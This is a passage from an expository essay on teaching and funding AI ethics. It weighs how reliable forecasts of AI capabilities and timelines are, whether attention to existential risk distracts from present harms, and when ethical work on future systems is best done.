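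If a presentist and a futurist must share the grant equally, both do better by funding incident reporting than by splitting the money. But a presentist who controls the whole grant does better by her own standards with the audits, and a futurist in the same position does better with the research on agents. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why shared projects appeal more to a coalition than to someone who decides alone and already knows her priorities.

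A common scale for risks would not settle the division either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated a wide range of AI risks. For false or misleading information, which is already a problem, they gave an average severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Such ratings can correct the assumption that only future systems could cause a catastrophe. But they measure how bad a problem is, and a funder also needs to know how much another grant would reduce it.

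A lecturer usually decides alone what to teach. She can justify spending a week on incident reporting, and perhaps another on tools for understanding models, because both would serve her students whichever view is right. For the remaining ten weeks, she has to decide how much anyone can usefully teach about systems that do not exist yet.

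## How well can future capabilities be forecast?

How much a lecturer can usefully teach about future systems depends partly on how well people can predict them. For a class on agents that run a company's recruitment for months at a time, she might want to know whether agents will be able to do this, when, how many employers will use them, and how they will affect applicants. Answering these questions requires forecasts of capability, timing, adoption and social effects, and forecasters have done much better at some of these than at others.

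### Dates for human-level AI

Predictions of when machines will match people have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected machines with human-level intelligence within three to eight years.

More recent forecasts draw on surveys of many experts instead of one enthusiast's prediction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

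*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of achieving this by 2047. Similar surveys had given 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the median moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year after barely changing in the previous six.

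ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their forecasts. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the predicted dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, far less than the dates for human-level AI.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance of success would reach 50 percent, and their answers put it 17 years away. The others estimated the chance by given years, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median moved to 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability,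 but the question told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, so deployment can't explain the later date if they followed their instructions.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They warn that their respondents are experts on AI, not forecasting, and that such large wording effects suggest even the averages are not an accurate guide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a newer panel that includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. Under the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human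 labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that date excludes the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40 percent and moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. A central date in the 2050s is no earlier than the one Müller and Bostrom reported more than a decade before. The respondents and definitions differ too much to show a trend, but it would be wrong to tell students that every group of experts now expects AGI within a few years.

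### Forecasts of what systems can do

Forecasts of capability are easier to check, because many of them concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

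People sometimes overestimate technology, too. The same forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median expert predicted $3.50 a kilogram for 2024, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the existing trend.

People forecast more accurately when they look only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters overestimated progress on one programming benchmark by about 7 percentage points and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20.

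We can't tell from these scores whom to trust about the more distant future. Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, but they predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected this later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction.

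Some recent forecasts have also gone wrong within months. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. When the 2026 panel began its survey on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

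In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that he reports, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), in which Todd takes part, were more optimistic, but gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

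According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do such mathematics, a gap that is no longer possible.

It is uncertain how far this success extends beyond proofs. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide which of infinitely many true statements are interesting, and sometimes have to create a theory before anyone can ask the right question. He doubted that AI could do either. Proofs are also unusual in that a computer can check them, whereas nobody has a program that checks whether a company hired the right person.

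### Measurements of paid work

An ethicist who wants to know whether an agent could run a recruitment department will learn more from tests on ordinary work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, but that figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026.

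*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, measured separate tasks instead of whole projects. People experienced in the relevant jobs provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's descriptions of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to above 70 percent by summer 2025. The researchers conclude that abilities improve gradually across many tasks at once and seldom leap ahead on a few. If the trend continues, models will complete most of these text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

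Steady progress on parts of a job can look like a leap when a test counts only finished jobs, as the Remote Labor Index does. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 83 percent of the time completes about 2 percent of such projects, while one that does so 96 percent of the time completes about 44 percent. Someone who watched only the finished projects would see almost no change for years and then a sudden jump. This makes it hard to forecast when a system will be good enough to work alone, even for someone who knows exactly how fast it is improving.

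Mertens and colleagues covered only text-based tasks, and freelance projects are probably easier to specify and hand over than most jobs. Neither test shows whether an agent could run a recruitment department. Together they make it reasonable to think that an agent could do much of the work, but not to assume that it could do all of it unsupervised.

Extending a trend works only while the trend lasts, and forecasters may have to choose between an old trend and a new one. Todd says this choice explains many of his forecasts that were too low. AI had begun to improve faster around 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would continue. He often picked a number halfway between the two trends, but AI kept improving at the faster pace.

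### What informed people expect now

Regular updates from forecasters at the AI Futures Project show how quickly expectations can move. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of new data from METR. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks he assumed a model would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

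In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They had learned that METR put Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI itself was causing perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

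Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about dates. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a member of this group, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who had publicly argued that the wait would be several decades. One crucial disagreement was over how much a benchmark score reveals about progress towards machines that can do every task. Ord is uncertain even about his own forecast. In Wiblin's interview, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world but could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

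| Source | What would arrive | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Even odds by 2038 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | About 40 percent chance by 2050 |

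Some of this spread comes from the definitions. Lifland's group and Ord could both be right if AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 and needs another 11 years before it could take over the world. But definitions can't explain all of the spread, because the panel's date is later than Ord's even though its standard is in some ways less demanding. The panel also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, and its members may now expect AGI earlier.

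### Adoption

Forecasts of adoption have gone wrong in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades some of the best-known public predictions about AI. Of the five predictions settled by September 2026, only the one about the mathematics olympiad had come true. Three of the four failures were about work. Radiologists did not become obsolete within five years of 2016, contrary to Geoffrey Hinton's prediction; AI did not write 90 percent of code by the end of 2025; and agents did not join the workforce that year in the sense that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested.

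Todd found the opposite error among most forecasters. The typical member of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. The people in Epoch AI's review expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by then, but it reached $30.4 billion. The Ledger picks attention-getting predictions, which tend to be bold claims by prominent people, while Todd looks mainly at surveys. Together, they suggest that company leaders expect adoption too soon and most other people expect it too late.

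Experts on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* forecast that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. Such use can grow quickly while the economy hardly changes, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people reorganise their work slowly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

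Ord suggests another reason for delay, even after a superintelligence exists. He compares such a system to a brilliant graduate who could learn any profession but has never reported a controversial story or led a company through a recession. Some of that experience takes calendar time to gain, however many copies of the system are running. He guesses that it could take the system from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This range is so wide that even with a perfect forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, the lecturer would know little about when it will replace a head of recruitment.

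### Social effects

Predictions of what technology will do to society have a worse record, although nobody has scored them as carefully. Lazar gives several examples in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Cass Sunstein warned in 2001, and Eli Pariser in 2011, that the internet would enclose people in echo chambers and filter bubbles, where they would see only what they already agreed with. Later research found a more complicated picture. Shoshana Zuboff feared that personalised advertising would turn people into marionettes, but studies found modest effects or none. Lazar thinks Zuboff was too ready to believe the companies selling the advertisements, a mistake that critics of AI hype also warn against.

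After capable language models appeared, some writers expected deepfakes and other synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions on their own. Dozens of countries then held elections in 2024, and Lazar points to an analysis from that year by Felix Simon, Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay, *AI's Impact on Elections Is Being Overblown*. It is still too early to dismiss the concern. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about the next thirty years, 86 percent thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

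Lazar's charge of technological determinism applies to all of these predictions. A technology's effect on a whole society depends on what it can do, but also heavily on human behaviour, including what else people read, whom they already trust and how institutions respond to the warning. Unlike a prediction of a benchmark score, a prediction of social harm may therefore turn out wrong because people took it seriously. For example, an election authority that expects deepfakes can prepare for them.

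Lazar chose his examples of failed predictions to illustrate a point, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. He also thinks the warnings about discriminatory algorithms were largely right. Epoch AI suggests that the 421 forecasters predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark results partly because they didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. A vaguer prediction, such as that AI will destroy democracy, is even harder to score because it has no date or measure.

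### How much accuracy ethics needs

Some decisions depend on when a capability will arrive. For example, a government that wants to retrain recruiters before AI agents replace them would like to know whether that will happen in two years or twenty, but nobody can reliably forecast this. Ord warns against responding to wide uncertainty by picking the most convenient date. He wants governments to guard against early arrival while also starting work that would take many years to produce benefits.

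A lecturer deciding whether to cover the subject needs to know only whether AGI is likely enough to justify a class. The panel's experts are the most cautious forecasters in the table, and their answers imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. A student who graduates at 22 in 2028 will be 59 in 2065, so even on these figures AGI is more likely than not to arrive during that student's working life. A lecturer who thinks a one-in-ten chance would justify a class therefore does not have to decide which of the table's dates is right.

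Such figures deserve little weight, since a change of wording can move them by decades. But a sceptic who would leave the subject out as too improbable needs to be confident that the true probability is below her threshold for including it. The forecasting record gives her little reason for that confidence, because recent forecasts of AI's abilities have more often been too low than too high.

Ethicists can also reason from a condition without assigning it a precise probability, if they have evidence that it is plausible. The results on text-based tasks are reasonable evidence that agents might one day run a recruitment department. But the condition covers only the capability. If the lecturer adds that such agents will make hiring fairer, or shut certain people out of work altogether, she is making the kind of social prediction with the weakest record. Lazar proposes preparing something like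 standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice once they know more about the systems and their effects.

Questions about responsibility depend much less on such predictions. Students can work out who owes a rejected applicant an explanation, and whether an employer may leave the decision to an unsupervised agent, without knowing when agents will start rejecting applicants or how many they will reject.

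## Does attention to future systems draw it away from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, attention and money spent on a future AI catastrophe do not reach the people whom AI harms today. This causal claim needs evidence. A lecturer who adds a class on unsupervised recruitment agents has to drop another because the course has a fixed length, but public concern about AI can grow, and so can the number of researchers and laws.

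### The argument and its advocates

The best-known statement of the argument is the June 2023 *Nature* editorial. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), the editorial likened warnings of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. Swoboda and colleagues find the same idea in remarks by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, and Gebru. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that political leaders use talk of extinction to cover their failure to deal with present problems. Nick Clegg also made the argument when he was Meta's president of global affairs. His example suggests that the distraction argument can serve the industry, as critics often say doomsday talk does.

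The argument returned in autumn 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called in September for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition had grown despite three years of warnings about extinction.

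Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick made a milder version of the argument in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thinks we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but fears that we will then be unable to talk about anything else, including how to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and his argument assumes only that attention is limited.

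Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
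3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it displaces present concerns. In brief, they answer:

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Does it displace present concerns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Investment rose steeply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both |
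| Executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but so are academics and civil society | More likely their existing power and resources | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but it is common in other industries |
| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

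The answers about companies and politicians are dated. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies care about immediate harms, citing Google's withdrawal of Gemini's image generator in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The withdrawal shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing failure, but it is little evidence of which risks its executives would like the public to discuss. In the warnings of September 2026, executives clearly drew attention to future risks, although a call to slow down also invites regulation.

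They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws to oversee the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Politicians now legislate against future catastrophes, so the remaining question is whether present harms get less attention as a result.

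Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider ineffective.

Their reconstruction omits the assumption that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. Nordmann didn't support that assumption either. The attention might have gone to unrelated topics, such as inflation or football. The answer may also differ for public concern, experts' work and politicians' time.

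### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

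Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table gives the average effect of reading the headlines about existential risk, in points on the scale. A dash means the article reports no such result, and bold marks effects that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

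| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| Capability of causing immediate risks (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. If anything, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. In June, participants also rated capability on a ten-point scale. The effects were +0.31 for existential risks and +0.14 for immediate ones, and neither was significant after correction. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

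One result does fit the distraction argument. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though after correction this effect narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Job losses may simply look smaller to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity. The larger June experiment did not replicate the drop, and its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their article's title makes a stronger claim.

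The ratings also didn't test how people divide limited time between present and future harms, which is what the distraction argument is about. A participant could give both bias and extinction a nine out of ten. The experiments also can't show what long exposure does, because participants saw only five headlines, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of public warnings.

Hoes's experiments didn't test what happens to research money, legislators' time or newspaper space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A blog post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current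 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, where they did relatively well.

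Trippenbach and colleagues studied what would move people to act and did not test whether one message weakens another. Their result still makes it less plausible that concern about extinction crowds out all other concerns. They want to reduce catastrophic risks themselves, so they had little reason to hope that this cause would rank last. They also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare from 2021 to 2025, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

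Search data from 2023 also suggest that attention to future systems did not draw it away from present harms. After warnings of extinction from AI became prominent that spring, searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the best-known AI ethics organisations rose. One statistical estimate associated greater interest in existential risk with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly fewer for copyright. But interest in AI as a whole was growing quickly, and no estimate of this kind can fully separate the effect of that growth from the effect of the warnings.

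News coverage may matter more than any single headline, because it affects which problems people hear about. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles, compared with 13 percent for discrimination and bias, 13.6 percent for privacy and about 25 percent for economic risks, such as job losses.

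Existential risk was far from dominant in the coverage, although a count of articles doesn't show which ones made the front page. It appeared almost four times as often as environmental harm, which 1.9 percent of articles mentioned. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, where 9.1 percent of articles mentioned existential risks and 0.7 percent mentioned environmental ones. Editors at these outlets may have replaced one subject with the other, or they may never have been interested in AI's use of water and electricity. Allaham and colleagues report totals for the whole period, so their figures can't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the warnings about existential risk began.

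The distraction argument is weak as a claim about public concern. People worry more about present harms than about extinction, and reading about extinction does not reliably change that.

### Expert time and money

A single researcher does face the scarcity that worried Nordmann, and a department with one post in AI ethics may have to choose between someone who studies superintelligence and someone who audits hiring software.

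Fear of extinction may bring the field as a whole people and money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated. The co-authorship study found that safety researchers and ethicists mostly work apart, and many safety researchers would probably not take up hiring audits if they lost interest in superintelligence. But some would, and students who have not yet chosen a subject could choose either one.

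Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the league was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms.

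These grants are evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction immediately took money away from AI ethics. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, because foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and the amounts might have been larger without the warnings. They also come from funders who already cared about social justice. Grants from a public research agency that funds both kinds of work from one budget would be a better test.

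Experts' concerns about AI are spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems received 21.6 percent. These figures measure concern rather than effort, and an expert who worries about disinformation may still work on something else.

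It is still unclear whether interest in future systems has reduced the total effort on present harms. Advocates of the distraction argument have not shown that it has, and the evidence against them is mostly a few grants from 2023.

### Political time

The clearest example of a crowded political agenda is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. Swoboda and colleagues find this emphasis natural, since a climate summit also concentrates on global warming rather than the loss of local habitats. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the companies whose models may discriminate also sell them around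 the world. Future risks did get most of the discussion at this summit, but they displaced present ones only if the government would otherwise have invited world leaders to talk about bias, which seems doubtful.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The paper adds that neither side of this dispute adequately describes the harms that people in the global South face.

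American state legislatures are a broader test because they now deal with both kinds of risk. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states working simultaneously on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

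The states that regulate the most advanced models have also addressed present ones. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, writing for a technology trade association, notes that California also enacted several laws on chatbots and on digital replicas of people. Its legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses Act", which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe as the first state ban on relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. When they wrote in September, the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. The number of bills doesn't show how much time legislators spent on each, but this record shows little sign that they neglected present systems.

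Discrimination is the exception. ABC News reports that state lawmakers have retreated from earlier attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, while laws to prevent catastrophe have advanced. The report attributes the retreat to governors, who vetoed or otherwise derailed the earlier, wide-ranging bills because they thought them too burdensome for the industry, much as in California's 2024 veto. Distraction would produce the same pattern, but to show that it was the cause, a critic would need a case in which a legislature dropped a bill on discrimination to make time for one on catastrophe.

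## Is ethical work better done early or late?

Work on future systems can be badly timed even if it takes nothing from the people AI harms today. An ethicist who starts too early may write about machines that nobody ever builds, while one who starts too late may find that companies have already made the choices she hoped to influence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge wrote the standard statement of this problem. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes his summary, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

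Suppose a company is designing an agent to run recruitment. Its engineers can easily make the agent record a reason for every rejection. If they don't, and thousands of employers reorganise their hiring around the agent, adding those records five years later will mean rewriting software and contracts. But at the design stage, the company may not know whether applicants will object more to the missing reasons or to the agent questioning their former colleagues.

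Acting early can have a large advantage. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. But that estimate is about systems already being developed, so it doesn't show that ethicists should start ten years before development begins.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but often manageable. Regulators coped fairly well with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel. The risks of aviation and nuclear power were harder to calculate, but a limited number of expert organisations could build in several layers of protection. In the early 1970s, before any harm had occurred, scientists observed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant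 DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, while experts assessed the danger.

Control was slower and more contentious when scientists had to discover how a technology did harm, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. It was also harder when the effects depended on how people reacted, or when one name covered many loosely related technologies. The article's examples of such names include "artificial intelligence".

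Ethicists can work out now what the owner of a biased recruitment agent would owe applicants, because we already know how the agent would wrong them. It is harder to predict how people will live once agents do most of their work, because that depends on reactions nobody can observe yet. The DNA moratorium may be a poor model for research on superintelligence, because it worked in a small scientific community that public funders could influence, whereas competing companies do most of the advanced research on AI.

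Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, many of which make mistakes easier to correct instead of depending on better predictions. He favoured small steps, low fixed costs and keeping several options open. An employer who followed this advice would try an AI recruitment agent in one department and keep enough human recruiters to take over again. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with these remedies.

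Flexible rules work even against harms that nobody foresaw, but not against irreversible ones such as extinction. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents flexible rules and the early study of possible futures as two separate ways out of the dilemma. They work better together, because an employer who has never considered how an AI agent might wrong job applicants may not notice the mistake she is supposed to correct.

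### Which work gains from an early start?

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some kinds of work lose much more than others when they are done early. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was more serious, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway.

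Ord gives four reasons for starting early. The first is course setting, which means checking whether people are working on the wrong thing. The sooner they change direction, the less effort they waste. The second is self-improvement, such as getting a degree, which is useful for longer if it comes early. The third is growth, which means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could lead to a hundred extra hours of work. The fourth is that some projects have serial depth, so each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain about this reason, since the business examples he knows suggest starting only a couple of years ahead.

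Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. Work that produced growth or set a better direction might be ten times as valuable if done early. He called these figures plausible but did not calculate them. A detailed ethics code for a recruitment agent that nobody has designed would be specific research. Teaching students to work out who is responsible for an unsupervised system is closer to self-improvement and growth, because they can apply the skill to whatever system is built. Ord also allowed for some early specific research, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible or to earn academic respect for the subject.

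Based on a then-recent survey of experts, he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, then putting more into specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule it is time for more specific work.

Shorter timelines weaken both of his figures. A movement that grows by 8 percent a year is ten times as large after 30 years but only about one and a half times as large after five. Starting specific research early also has less of a downside, because ethicists can now study agents that people already use.

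### A simple model

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Let *p* be the chance that work done now will still be relevant when highly capable systems arrive, and *k* its extra leverage, which is high if, say, companies can still change their designs cheaply. Early work is worth *p* × *k*. Let *q* be the chance that the systems arrive before anybody has done the late work. If late work is fully relevant when ready in time and worthless otherwise, it is worth 1 − *q*.

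| Chance of staying relevant (*p*) | Leverage (*k*) | Chance the systems arrive first (*q*) | Early work | Late work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Start |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Start |

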